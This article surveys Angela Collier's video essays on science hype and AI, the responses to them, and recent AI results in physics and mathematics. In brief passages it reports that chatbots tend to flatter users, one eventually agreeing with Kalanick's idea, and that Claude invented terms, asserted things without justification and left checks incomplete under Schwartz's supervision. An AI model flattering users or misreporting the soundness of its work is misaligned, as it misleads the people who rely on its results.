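# Angela Collier's YouTube videos on AI hype, tech billionaires and AI doom

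## The channel, its style and its audience

Angela Collier is a theoretical astrophysicist who makes long video essays on her YouTube channel, acollierastro. She covers physics, science communication and artificial intelligence. In her AI videos, the earliest from 2023, she is sceptical of what companies, journalists and rich enthusiasts say the technology can do.

Collier earned a doctorate in physics from the University of Kentucky in 2019, then worked at the University of Colorado Boulder and at JILA, a research institute there. In those years Collier used computers to study galaxies. Most nearby disc galaxies have a bar, an elongated band of stars across the middle, and sit inside a halo of dark matter, unseen material that astronomers infer from its gravity. In *The Coupling of Galactic Dark Matter Halos with Stellar Bars*, Collier and Madigan (2021) simulated ten billion years of three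 galaxies that began with the same disc of stars. In one galaxy the dark matter orbited in the same direction as the stars, in another it orbited in the opposite direction, and in the third half of it orbited each way.

The bar's gravity traps dark matter that orbits in the same direction as the stars. It slows an orbit that has run ahead of the bar and speeds up one that has fallen behind, so the orbit swings back and forth across the bar and stays with it. The trapped dark matter forms a second bar, more than twice as tall as the stellar one. Dark matter orbiting the other way can't line up with the bar. Its orbits pass the bar quickly and linger at right angles to it, so dark matter builds up there. Collier and Madigan predict that the Milky Way has both structures, which would give astronomers new places to look for signals from dark matter. They acknowledge that their model leaves out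 gas, so its bars should come out longer than observed ones, and that they don't compare it directly with real, gas-rich galaxies.

### What a video is like

The videos are much less polished than those of the big science channels. In a mid-2026 list of twelve recommended channels for the Perimeter Institute, a physics research centre in Canada, Chris Thomson describes Collier talking directly to the camera, with dry humour and many quick cuts, for between 20 minutes and two hours. At least one video is longer. In an early successful video about string theory, Collier played a video game, *The Binding of Isaac*, while explaining the physics.

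Collier's videos are more carefully built than their manner suggests. The April 2026 video *physicists don't know how planes work* (Collier, 2026) is about Lord Kelvin, the Victorian physicist who dismissed commercial flight shortly before the Wright brothers flew. Its notes list an introduction and three numbered parts, with an interlude between the first and second whose title is in the alternating capitals that people use online for mockery. The credits come at about 42 minutes, followed by a "discussion section". The source list has biographies of Kelvin, an interview with him about aeronautics, a lecture on how wings work, an article on fusion power and an episode of *MythBusters*. Collier asks viewers not to buy one of the listed books, apparently because the print-on-demand edition is poor.

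Thomson interprets the video as a defence of Kelvin that also warns against expecting experts in narrow fields to know everything. The video's third part is titled "aviation was not his field".

The channel seems to have found its audience around 2023. That spring, a physics blogger whom many physicists read still introduced Collier as someone new. The blurb for Nebula's *like Angela Collier*, an episode of a podcast about how science YouTubers do their jobs, describes Collier as "exploding" onto the scene and attributes a year of growth to an engaging style. The blurb is advertising copy from a streaming service that also carries Collier's videos, but the timing agrees with what the bloggers wrote.

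### String theory and Feynman

In 2023, physicists passed around Collier's video "string theory lied to us and now science communication is hard". String theory is the proposal that elementary particles are tiny vibrating strings. Its appeal is that it might unite gravity and quantum physics, and popular books promoted it heavily from the 1980s on. No experiment has confirmed it. In the video, Collier tells the theory's history and how its supporters presented it to the public.

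Peter Woit, a mathematician and theorist at Columbia University, gave Collier's video *string theory lied to us and now science communication is hard* his "strongest recommendation" in a 2023 blog post of the same title, and found it both hilarious and brilliant. He had never heard of Collier before, but he had been attacking string theory for almost twenty years, so his enthusiasm isn't surprising.

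The astrophysicist Peter Coles, who blogs as telescoper, gave a more reserved recommendation in *String theory lied to us and now science communication is hard…* (30 April 2023). He complained that the video was a bit long for what it had to say and that the game was very irritating, but he still told readers to watch to the end. He thought its most important message was that hype about string theory had added to public distrust of science and the media. He conceded that a string theorist would probably not enjoy the video.

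In the comments under Woit's post, the mathematical physicist John Baez said he liked the video a lot but winced at Collier's guess that the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, had predicted a particle called the pion. Hideki Yukawa predicted the pion in 1935, decades before the Standard Model existed. Baez didn't think the slip mattered to the argument, and that seems right, since the argument is about publicity. Still, it's an easy mistake to make in an hour of informal talk, and an editor might have caught it. Baez slightly preferred an older video of Collier's about physics cranks, which cites his "Crackpot Index", a joke scoring system for home-made theories. He especially liked its answer to what happens if the cranks turn out to be right.

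In November 2024 Collier released "The sham legacy of Richard Feynman", a video of nearly three hours about the American physicist who shared a Nobel Prize for work on quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact. Feynman became famous outside physics through books of comic anecdotes, above all *Surely You're Joking, Mr. Feynman!* The fullest record of the video's reception is *The Greatest Showman* (2024), a thread that the user AlSweigart opened on the discussion site MetaFilter on 11 December. According to AlSweigart, Collier spent a year reading every Feynman book on sale at Amazon. She argues that Feynman wrote none of them, since other people compiled them from his spoken words, and that the stories he told about himself are almost certainly inventions. She also criticizes the "Feynman bros", admirers who copy his persona.

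Another user, solotoro, pointed to the passage about a minute and a half in where Collier calls Feynman an amazing physicist who contributed a lot. Collier disputes his ranking on popular lists of great physicists, which put him third, behind Newton and Einstein. Nearly any physicist would give that place to James Clerk Maxwell, who worked out the theory of electricity and magnetism.

### The complaint about overselling

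In her videos on string theory and Feynman, Collier compares what specialists know with what the public has heard, and blames the people who promoted the unconfirmed theory or the man. The comparison fits Feynman less well, because learning that some anecdotes were made up doesn't show whether physics is reliable. Her AI videos take the same approach to a technology. One of them, "there is nothing new here", responds to a news story about an AI research assistant from Google.

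It is easy to show that people have oversold science, but the discussion of these videos doesn't supply enough evidence that overselling reduces the public's trust in science. Coles asserts that it does. A commenter under Woit's post, signing as bryan, offers something closer to a case. As an engineering student, he read a popular book on superstrings and came away thinking the theory was probably true. He also expected the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, to find supersymmetry, a family of extra particles that many string theorists hoped for. He remembers later gathering from Woit's blog that physicists had put the odds nearer 10 percent. The popular account misled him, but he kept reading physics blogs and watching physics videos, which doesn't suggest a loss of trust. Settling the question would take surveys over time.

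Collier also uses hard-selling titles, such as "String theory lied to us" and "sham legacy". On MetaFilter the user gwint, who had not watched the video about Feynman, objected that nobody should say "sham legacy" about a man whose science was sound. On learning that Collier agreed about the science, gwint concluded that the title was clickbait. Defenders answered, correctly, that the video deals with the objection almost at once. However, far more people see a title than watch three hours of argument, and those who only see the title may pick up a belief about Feynman that Collier doesn't hold. That is a fault by the standard the string theory video sets for other people, though a much smaller one than promoting an untested theory for decades.

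### Who watches

Some of the audience is professional. Woit, Coles and Baez all work in or near theoretical physics, and Thomson's list sets Collier beside much larger operations such as Veritasium, PBS Space Time and SciShow. Thomson's reasons are Collier's scientific background, rigorous research and "intellectual honesty", together with a readiness to call out junk science. (The twelfth channel on the list is the Perimeter Institute's own.)

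At least one teacher also uses the videos. *For your consideration*, a page of recommended viewing on a staff website at Old Dominion University in Virginia, lists four of Collier's videos on AI. It files two under automation, "Vibe physics" under research and responsible conduct, and the reply to the Google story under science communication. These categories are sensible, because much of what Collier says about AI concerns how people talk about research. The page also lists many other critics of AI, so its compiler was probably already sympathetic to her views.

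Collier's audience also includes hobbyists. In *Channel reccomendation*, a forum post, a self-described physics nerd complains that most physics channels are sensational, stop at undergraduate material, or amount to a university course too hard for anyone without a master's degree. The poster argues that Collier offers unfamiliar physics without talking down to people, and handles subjects such as the treatment of women in science with maturity. The poster's favourite videos cover antimatter, dark matter, Feynman and "relativistic mass", but not AI.

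Other viewers already knew the Feynman books and could be disappointed by the video. In *Dr. Angela Collier's "The Sham Legacy of Richard Feynman"*, a short blog post of November 2024, the blogger recalls having the books as a child and finding them almost as wild as *Doctor Who*. The blogger was disappointed at first but ended up grateful for the research. On MetaFilter, the user atoxyl, who had watched the whole video and mostly admired it, thought it made the ghostwriting sound more shocking than it was, since atoxyl's own copy credits the co-author inside.

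People disagree more about Collier's informality than about her opinions. Coles found the video game irritating, but bryan defended it as a normal way to hold the attention of an audience that grew up on live streams, and compared it to the chess grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura chatting through games online. Speaking off the cuff, bryan argued, leaves a speaker open to error but lets viewers follow the thinking. All of these views come from people who cared enough to write them down, so they can't be assumed to represent the many viewers who say nothing.

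### The videos on AI, and some terms

Arguments about AI often go wrong because the term covers so much. In machine learning, a program's behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote by hand. In Collier's galaxy simulations, by contrast, the physicist writes the law of gravity into the code and the computer works out what follows. A large language model, or LLM, is a machine-learning system trained on huge quantities of text to produce text. ChatGPT runs on LLMs.

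Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would be AI that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks that a person can. There is no agreed test for it, which is one reason people disagree about how close a given system comes. AI hype, in the sense relevant to these videos, means claims that go beyond the evidence about what AI does or will soon do.

Two more terms belong to a different argument, about danger. AI doom is the view that advanced AI may kill humanity or permanently strip it of power. People who hold this view usually prefer the term "existential risk". Longtermism is the ethical view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. Its supporters usually argue that vastly more people may live in the future than are alive now, so even a small cut in the chance of extinction could matter enormously. People often hold both views, but neither depends on the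 other. Someone who gives no thought to the distant future can still worry that AI will kill everyone in 2035, and a longtermist may think pandemics are a bigger threat than AI.

Five of Collier's videos bear on AI or on the technology billionaires who promote it. For three of them, the item that Collier was answering fixes the earliest possible date:

- "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway" (2023) is a general essay on what AI tools can and can't do.
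- "billionaires want you to know they could have done physics" (early 2025 at the latest) is about rich men from the technology industry and their claims on the subject.
- "there is nothing new here" (February 2025 or later) responds to a *New Scientist* article of 19 February 2025, which asked whether Google's research assistant could give scientists "superpowers".
- "vibe physics" (2025 or later) takes its title from Travis Kalanick, a founder of Uber, whose podcast remarks about exploring quantum physics with chatbots drew mockery from Landymore, in *The Former CEO of Uber Kind of Sounds Like He’s Losing It*.
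- "this is what 2 years of chatgpt does to your brain" (January 2026 or later) discusses a career column in *Nature* by Marcel Bucher, an academic who lost two years of work with a single click.

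## The 2023 essay "AI does not exist but it will ruin everything anyway"

This is the earliest and most general of the videos, and it runs about an hour. Collier argues that the programs companies sell as AI don't understand anything, and that companies will give them important work anyway. She describes everyday harms, such as being refused a bank account or losing a job, none of which requires a machine smarter than people.

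The video's description, which also appears on *For your consideration*, calls machine-learning programs "helpful and cool as long as you know their limitations". At its strongest, Collier's argument is that such a program picks up patterns from examples without knowing what the examples are about, so it can fail in ways that would astonish someone who does know. A person aware of this can check the output and still benefit from it. But the examples come from an unequal world, and a program that learns from them will repeat the inequality, so nobody should let it make decisions. She predicts that firms will do so anyway, replacing staff with the program, finding that it isn't good enough, and then taking people back as contractors or on lower pay.

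The fullest reply is *Response to Dr. Collier on AI*, a 2023 post by a data scientist in the lending industry who blogs at A Trivial Knot. He also wants to deflate the hype and agrees with much of the essay, but he thinks Collier got one fact about credit badly wrong and blames computers for faults that people also have.

### The word "AI"

The data scientist agrees that AI does not exist in the sense most people have in mind, which is artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI was still hypothetical. In universities, he explains, AI is a broad research field that includes machine learning, which in turn includes deep learning, the use of layered networks of simple calculating units. A tic-tac-toe program with a hand-written winning strategy also counts as AI. He admits that data scientists are no more careful with the term than the public, since they apply it to whatever they build next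 but not to their earlier work.

Some viewers on web forums objected to the title, and at least one gave up on the video because of it. They pointed out that people have used "AI" for decades to mean any program that imitates intelligent behaviour, including the code that controls video game characters. They also cited ELIZA, a 1966 chatbot that followed a few simple rules, such as answering "You hate me" with a question about what made the user think so. People can call ELIZA AI without believing that it understood the conversation.

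In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026), a prominent critic of AI companies, traces the term to a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. John McCarthy and his co-authors needed one label for a mixed set of problems, and it had to appeal to a funder and set their work apart from cybernetics, a neighbouring line of research. So the forum users are right that the term is old, and the data scientist is right that it is marketing. Bender also argues that putting protein folding, chess and translation under one name suggests a single flexible machine, when engineers built a separate system for each. That argument is weaker now that one large language model can translate, write code and describe a photograph.

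"AI does not exist" is false in the ordinary sense of the word "AI". If it means that AGI does not exist, the claim was hardly controversial in 2023, but it is harder to settle in late 2026 because programs do far more and there is still no agreed test. The rest of the essay doesn't depend on the claim, since a program that wrongly refuses someone a loan does the same damage whatever its makers call it.

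### Errors and who can spot them

Collier's main illustration is a program that recognises cats. If its makers also want it to recognise toy cats and glass figurines of cats, they might add pictures of those to the training examples. The program may then label a glass beaker as a cat, because the examples included shiny, transparent objects labelled as cats but no information about why they counted.

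The data scientist replies that people make similar mistakes all the time. Philosophers call explaining a word by pointing at examples "ostensive definition", and any set of examples fits more than one rule. A learner who sees someone point at a glass cat has to guess whether "cat" means the shape or the material. The data scientist is right that both people and computers face this difficulty when they learn from examples. But people have much more knowledge to draw on, so anyone who has washed a beaker, for example, knows that it is for holding liquid.

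*AI Doesn't Exist*, an admiring blog post, retells Collier's example of ChatGPT writing a school paper on Pocahontas. On the second page, Pocahontas talks to trees and her best friend is a singing raccoon, because ChatGPT's training data included the plot of the Disney cartoon as well as the history. The post then wrongly describes ChatGPT as a long chain of yes-or-no steps that programmers wrote. More usefully, the blogger describes a chatbot that their employer built on ChatGPT to answer questions from its product manuals. It worked better than the old search engine, but some of its answers were wrong enough to flabbergast the blogger.

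Someone who wrote the manuals notices such answers, and most people would notice the raccoon. Collier's advice to know the limits is enough in these cases, but it helps much less when people ask a question because they have no idea of the answer. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, an NPR report from November 2026, describes a test of seven chatbots for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, just before the US midterm elections, 14 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in ten for ChatGPT, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in three for Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic responded that part of the test used its interface for developers, where some safeguards may have been inactive, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

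These chatbots are far better than the ChatGPT of 2023, but the problem remains. A voter can't tell a wrong registration deadline from a right one without checking the election office's website, which the voter could have done in the first place.

### Bias and medical decisions

Collier uses skin disease as an example of biased data. Some conditions look different on darker skin, but doctors learn mostly from photographs of white people and may miss them in Black patients. A program trained on the same photographs will miss them too.

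The data scientist accepts all of this but stresses that the problem began with people and is hard to correct in both cases. In a similar argument among forum users, one thought that a person can learn about a bias and try to compensate for it, and another replied that prejudiced people seldom recognise their prejudice.

A biased program can still be worth using if it does better than the doctor a patient would otherwise see, and some patients can't get to a doctor at all. This is a problem for a flat rule that AI should not make decisions. A defender of the rule could answer that doctors err in different ways, so a second opinion may catch the first doctor's mistake, while one widely used program makes the same mistake everywhere.

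Utah is testing the kind of AI decision-making that Collier opposes, though the stakes are low and the supervision loosens in stages. Since 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health has been issuing new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, in a pilot that Becker's Hospital Review described that month in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions after they are issued up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

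Acne is a skin condition, so Collier's example is relevant to the pilot. Black people make up one or two percent of Utah's population. If the patients resemble the state, the first 500 will include between five and ten Black patients, too few to reveal anything but a large difference in how well the program serves them. A weekly sample would have the same problem, so the state would have to seek out Black patients' cases to detect a smaller difference.

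### Credit decisions

About 28 minutes in, Collier says banks must have a human check mortgage applications and shows part of a press release as evidence. The data scientist, who works in this business, calls the claim "completely untrue".

He is right. In the press release, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB, 2022), a US regulator, told lenders that they must give the specific reasons whenever they refuse an applicant, even if a complex algorithm made the decision. It added that lenders can't use the excuse that their technology is too complicated, opaque or new, but it didn't ask them to have a person check the decisions.

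This leaves lenders with a technical problem. Many use logistic regression, a formula that adds up weighted facts about the applicant, so they can see fairly easily what lowered the score. According to the data scientist, they are moving to methods such as gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees and is harder to explain. When he wrote, nobody knew which explanations regulators would accept.

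The current rules also allow a refusal that no person has looked at. CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the official commentary on the credit regulation, covers lenders that refuse people using a scoring system. These lenders may, for example, compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark, and report the largest shortfalls. Suppose this group averages 40 points for time in a job and 30 for existing debts, and an applicant gets 10 and 25. The main reason for refusal is then time in the job. The commentary has separate instructions for lenders that have a person decide.

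The data scientist discovered Collier through her video on Gell-Mann amnesia, the habit of noticing a writer's mistakes on a familiar subject and then trusting that writer on everything else. He sees its relevance to his own post. A viewer who learns about the mortgage mistake has reason to check the essay's other facts.

He is less convincing about Collier's next example. She imagines someone who can't get a bank account because an algorithm has matched their name to that of a fraudster from before they were born. He calls this failure "incredibly unlikely", but something similar had already happened to many people. In 2011 a Nissan dealership in California refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car on credit because his name resembled one on a government list of terrorists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Supreme Court rules no right to sue for some wrongly labeled* (2021). The resulting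 lawsuit against the credit agency TransUnion covered 8,185 people whose files contained this kind of false information. The Supreme Court ruled that only 1,853 of them could sue, because only their reports had gone to other businesses.

In 2021 the CFPB warned companies about shoddy name-matching that had made people lose out on homes and jobs. These cases are weak evidence about modern AI because the errors came from crude comparisons of names, but they do show that businesses act on such matches.

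US rules have loosened since Collier made the video. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists the opinion on name-matching and the 2022 circular on complex algorithms as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. Lenders must still give reasons, because the law itself requires it.

A change in April 2026 matters more for bias. The bureau will no longer use disparate impact, a statistical method for finding unintentional discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026). A program that isn't given an applicant's race can still reject Black applicants more often if it relies on information that correlates with race, such as an address. Under the new rule, which took effect on 21 July, the credit discrimination law doesn't make lenders liable for such neutral-looking practices, as the NCLC, a consumer law centre, explains. Collier was wrong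 about the human check, but borrowers now have less protection from the bias she warned about than in 2023.

### Art and copying

Collier also complains that AI art is bad and that people shouldn't have to look at it. The data scientist, who makes art as a hobby and doesn't much like AI art, replies that bad art is fine. Much of the free art online is amateur work, and artists who charge nothing owe their viewers nothing. If people see pictures they dislike, he would blame the algorithm that showed them. That is partly fair, but a generator lets one person post thousands of pictures a day, which makes any feed harder to sort.

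The argument about copying is more serious. Collier objects to asking a program for a song in the style of Prince. The data scientist answers that musicians have always imitated each other's styles, which is why genres exist. Human artists also learn from examples and sometimes plagiarise by accident. He would like to see a study of how often image generators produce near-copies of their training pictures, and he warns against rushing to strengthen copyright.

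He has the stronger argument about style. Prince learned much from James Brown, and a rule against sounding like someone else would have silenced their imitators and many good musicians. The analogy is weaker for training, because no apprentice musician copies millions of recordings to build a product. Whether a company that does so should pay the people who made the recordings is a separate question from whether the resulting songs sound like Prince.

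### Jobs

The data scientist thinks Collier's prediction about jobs "sounds about right" but is overconfident. He thinks machine learning seldom beats experts unless it can learn from many clear right answers, such as checkmate in chess or the repayment of a loan, and he didn't expect ChatGPT to beat them. He found it "practically useless" for his own coding and writing because it got him at best 75 percent of the way, and the remaining work used up the time he had saved.

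That verdict has not lasted. By October 2026, AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, although a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. The data scientist's own reasoning helps explain the change. Programming has plenty of clear right answers because a computer can run code and test whether it works.

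Even so, some firms have done roughly what Collier predicted. KSL's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts*, an Associated Press story from October 2026, describes how Klarna, a Swedish payments company, began recruiting human customer service staff again in 2025. Its chief executive admitted that it had gone too far in relying on a chatbot to cut costs. Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. Hiring managers told the staffing firm Robert Half that the technology needed more human oversight than they expected and couldn't replace what experienced staff knew about the organisation.

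It is harder to tell how common this is. In February 2026, the firm Careerminds polled 600 human resources professionals who had made layoffs in the past year. Of the organisations that had cut jobs because of AI, 35.6 percent had already refilled more than half of the roles, and another 32.7 percent had refilled between a quarter and a half, according to HRD's *Businesses rush to rehire staff after regretted AI-driven cuts*. Hong (2026) reports in *‘AI rebounding’* that employers are asking back nearly 20 percent of the US workers they replaced with AI. This lower figure is compatible with the poll, since a firm can refill a role with someone new. But much of this evidence comes from companies that sell hiring or staffing services, which gives them a reason to publicise firms that regret their cuts.

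There is less evidence that people return on worse terms. The subtitle of TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced* states lower pay as fact, but the claim rests on a forecast by the research firm Forrester, which expects half of AI layoffs to be quietly reversed, with the jobs going offshore or paying significantly less. The returning workers in Hong's article are demanding higher pay and more job security, but that doesn't show they get either. A firm that badly needs its old staff's knowledge has less power to cut their wages than one that can move the work abroad.

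All of this may affect only a small share of jobs. In early 2026 Gallup asked Americans who were out of work because of a layoff to give the main cause in their own words, and only 1 percent named AI. TechSpot reported on an October 2025 survey of 321 customer service leaders, in which only 20 percent had reduced headcount. Companies have since announced more AI-related cuts, affecting tens of thousands of people. Workers may also not know why they lost a job, and Gallup's question misses people whom firms decided not to hire. Still, even if the true share were several times Gallup's figure, it would be a small part of all layoffs.

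## Billionaires, chatbots and whether AI can do physics

The 2023 essay is about what companies do with AI. Collier turns to billionaires in "billionaires want you to know they could have done physics", which came out around December 2024. *Billionaires Could be a Rare Breed of Physicist* (Ken, 2025) summarizes her complaint that billionaires exploit people but still want the public to find them smart and relatable.

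The video also reviews *Atlas Shrugged*, Ayn Rand's 1957 novel in which the most talented inventors and industrialists, led by the brilliant engineer John Galt, go on strike and the economy falls apart without them. According to Ken, Collier explains why no real person could do the work of a whole company and get rich without employees, as Galt does. If a fortune depends on thousands of other people's work, it is poor evidence of how its owner would have done in a physics department. People who never tried physics can also safely claim they could have done it, since nobody can test the claim.

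Ken's article on the technology site HackerNoon is a light-hearted reply to Collier. He studied physics while dreaming of a billion dollars, and failed a lot of classes. He calls Collier's arguments great, but suggests that a company is a kind of giant physics model, with people and materials in place of equations. His main example is Elon Musk's quarrel on X with Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who said he had written 80 technical papers since January 2022. Ken answers that Musk has a similar number of patents, and asks whether physicists who build rockets that land themselves can say their boss is bad at physics.

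They might well say so. Running a rocket company takes some understanding of rockets, but choosing good engineers and raising money are different skills from working out something new about nature. Ken partly concedes this when he notes that Musk had a team and that nobody peer-reviews patents. He agrees completely with Collier that billionaires should go back to college. He thinks struggling with physics would show them how hard their employees' work is.

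### Kalanick and "vibe physics"

On the *All-In* podcast of 11 July 2025, Uber founder Travis Kalanick said he would question ChatGPT or Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, until he reached "the edge of what's known in quantum physics". He said he then did "vibe physics", by analogy with vibe coding, in which people get AI to write software by describing what they want, and that he had come "pretty damn close to some interesting breakthroughs". Gizmodo's *Billionaires Convince Themselves AI Chatbots Are Close to Making New Scientific Discoveries* quotes his remarks at length.

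Kalanick was more careful than the mockery suggests. He called himself a "super amateur hour physics enthusiast" and wondered what PhD students and postdocs could do with the same tool. He said Grok made many mistakes, which he corrected, and that users have to "double and triple check". When host Jason Calacanis asked whether the chatbots could come up with a new theory, Kalanick said no, because they were too wedded to what is known. He said getting one to accept his own new idea was like pulling a donkey, but that it eventually agreed he had something.

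That last remark reveals the flaw in his method. Anthropic's *Introducing our Science Blog* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models can make up results and be "overly sycophantic", meaning they tend to tell users what they want to hear. If Kalanick argues with a chatbot until it agrees, its agreement is evidence only of his persistence. Musk made a similar mistake, according to Gizmodo. He thought AGI was close because Grok had answered materials science questions that he believed no book or website covered, but he may just have reached the limits of his own knowledge.

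Collier responded with the video "vibe physics". In the passage that *For your consideration* quotes, she argues that experts earn respect by working at something for a long time, and that some people have always resented this. She says these people now think a "chat box" gives them the same skills, and they demand the same respect. "They don't even have to learn calculus," she says, and she uses Kalanick's donkey comparison to describe what they do instead.

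She is right about the skills. The resentment is harder to find in what Kalanick said, since he presented himself as an amateur and expected trained physicists to do better. Landymore quotes a remark that fits her description more closely, because it treats a physics education as something money can buy in bulk. Kalanick said that if you had a model that was the best in the world at the scientific method, adding more chips would be like having "a thousand more PhD students working for you".

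Gizmodo's *All-In Podcast Boys Poke Fun at Uber Founder’s ‘AI Psychosis’* describes how the hosts later made fun of Kalanick, in the episode of 15 August. Calacanis brought up Kalanick's physics and proposed "a little welfare check". "AI psychosis" is a popular term, with no medical definition, for delusions that worsen as someone talks to a chatbot. Another host, David Sacks, called it a moral panic and asked whether it just meant people doing too much research. A third, Chamath Palihapitiya, blamed loneliness. In July, Palihapitiya had gone further than Kalanick, predicting that models trained on artificial data would be able to take any problem and "just figure it out".

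Nothing Kalanick said on the podcast shows that he was ill. Plenty of healthy people are overconfident about subjects they haven't studied. It would have been more useful to ask him for the near-breakthroughs and show them to a physicist.

### What AI has done in mathematics and physics

Gizmodo's July article also stated that chatbots can't make discoveries on their own because they only put together likely words. Many people believed this in 2025, but it is no longer tenable. In 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of difficult open problems in mathematics. It also solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven "Millennium" problems with million-dollar prizes. Matt von Hippel, a physicist turned science journalist, describes mathematicians wondering what will be left of the work they built their lives around in his Halloween post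 on 4gravitons, *An AI Apocalypse, but Just for You*.

Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, points out that physics problems often depend on intuition and on choosing the right approximation, whereas mathematicians have a definite statement to prove. Even so, some physicists quickly changed their minds about AI. In the summer of 2025, Alex Lupsasca, then at Vanderbilt University, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a problem from one of his own papers. Harvard Gazette (2026) reports that in under 30 minutes it did calculations that had taken him considerable time and effort. Because he had already solved the problem, he could recognise the right answer. He called AI the most significant change in theoretical physics in his lifetime, and that October he became the first hire of a new OpenAI science programme.

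Early in 2026 Lupsasca and several other physicists published a result about gluons, the particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. It concerns the scattering amplitude, a quantity used to calculate how likely a given outcome is when particles collide. Most specialists assumed that the amplitude was zero for one arrangement of gluons, but the physicists found an exception. They worked out the amplitude for a few small numbers of gluons and got messy formulas, but they suspected that a simple one would cover any number.

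This is a harder version of a familiar puzzle. Someone who adds up the odd numbers gets 1, then 4, then 9, then 16, and may guess that the total is always a square, but that guess still needs a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro simplified the messy gluon formulas for a special case and guessed the general pattern. An internal OpenAI model then worked for 12 hours, reached the same formula and proved it. The physicists who had posed the problem checked the formula by hand, using a standard method that builds the amplitude for many particles from the amplitudes for fewer. A follow-up paper extended the work to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

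Von Hippel, who used to work in this field, thinks the 12-hour run achieved about what an unusually bright student would contribute in several months. The guess was easy once the formulas were simplified. The proof was more interesting because it began with an old-fashioned technique that none of the authors regularly used. He would be impressed by a student who had learned that technique from someone else in the department, but less so by a model trained on the whole field's papers, although he thinks such suggestions could help specialists who rarely read outside their own area. He also complained that the physicists hadn't published their prompts, so it was hard to tell how much they had guided the AI. Lupsasca did post a transcript for the graviton paper.

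Von Hippel then asked for something harder, writing that he would start to worry when AI solved one of his old field's big outstanding problems. One of his examples was the six-particle amplitude "to nine loops" in a simplified relative of the theory of gluons. The number of loops is a rough measure of a calculation's precision, and the work grows exponentially or faster with each one. Physicists had reached eight, according to *The Disordered Universe 2025* (2026), by "bootstrapping", which meant working out what kinds of function the answer could be, then using symmetries and known special cases to narrow down the possibilities. In a talk that June, the physicist Anastasia Volovich had already proposed the nine-loop calculation as a benchmark for any "AI takeover".

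Staff at Anthropic read the post and solved the problem with Claude for about $1,000, using a model that was not internal. The company then paid von Hippel to write about it, on the condition he set that he would give his own opinion. He had wrongly expected the known recipe to need far more computing power than an academic could get, so that only a new technique would work. Another group got most of the same result at around the same time with much less help from AI. The calculation therefore shows that AI can carry out a long, difficult recipe, which is a large part of theoretical physics, but it is weaker evidence that AI can come up with new concepts. Von Hippel doubts that Anthropic could have done it six months earlier.

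Von Hippel also has a better explanation than Kalanick's for why chatbots might fail to go beyond what is known. Scientists seldom write down how they got their ideas, and their papers leave out the wrong turns and hunches, so a model trained on those papers has few examples of how discoveries are made. If that is right, the weakness could shrink as physicists work with AI and leave records of correcting it. But he doesn't think technical skill will settle quantum gravity, the problem that attracts so many string theorists and amateurs. He thinks progress there depends on which unwelcome assumptions physicists are willing to accept.

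### Knowing when the answer is right

Kalanick's guess about PhD students and postdocs has held up well. That doesn't justify his confidence in his own near-breakthroughs, because an expert's success with AI doesn't show that an amateur could recognise a breakthrough.

After von Hippel wrote about the nine-loop result, readers began sending him discoveries they had made with AI. In his 4gravitons post *Showing Me Your Amateur Breakthrough Is Evidence That It’s Wrong*, he explains why this is a bad sign. Physicists are so specialised that only a few people can judge a given idea, and those people write the papers on the subject. Anyone who had read the papers would know whom to contact, so someone who writes to a journalist instead probably hasn't read them and can't tell whether the AI has produced physics or nonsense.

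Bad physics theories are harder to recognize by their style than they used to be. Capital letters and talk of persecution often marked the home-made theories that John Baez mocked in his Crackpot Index, but a chatbot can make a bad theory look like a journal article. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur who receives theories of physics every day, complained in a question-and-answer session that a lot of AI-generated material, including scientific papers, looks good but turns out to be "hollow and silly" (Wolfram 2026).

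Even an expert has to check an AI's physics closely. In *Vibe physics*, a March 2026 post on Anthropic's blog, Schwartz describes supervising Claude for two weeks through a calculation that he would give a second-year graduate student. Claude did all the calculations, but the paper's central formula was wrong until Schwartz caught the error. Without a supervisor like Schwartz, who has written a textbook on quantum field theory, the error could easily have stayed in. Digital Watch's *Claude Opus 4.5 used in supervised theoretical physics research workflow* lists his other complaints, which include invented terms, unjustified assertions and incomplete checks. He still considers the finished paper a valuable contribution to quantum field theory.

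He concluded that AI was "not doing end-to-end science yet", but also wrote that there was no going back. He spoke at the American Physical Society's 2026 summit in Denver, where early-career physicists had come for practical career advice. Physics World reports that he was much more optimistic about AI than the other speakers and predicted that it would inevitably have a role in physics.

Mathematicians have an advantage here, because they can sometimes have a computer check every step of a proof. They also need some way to sort good attempts from bad ones. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* described an attempt on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero. The conjecture is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. Claude failed to prove it, but one of roughly six hundred attempts showed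 that at least 67.2 percent of those zeros are where Riemann expected, von Hippel explains on 4gravitons. The previous best was 41.6 percent. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard told Scientific American, for *No, AI Didn’t Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math*, that the problem had needed a real new idea and that this result seemed to supply one.

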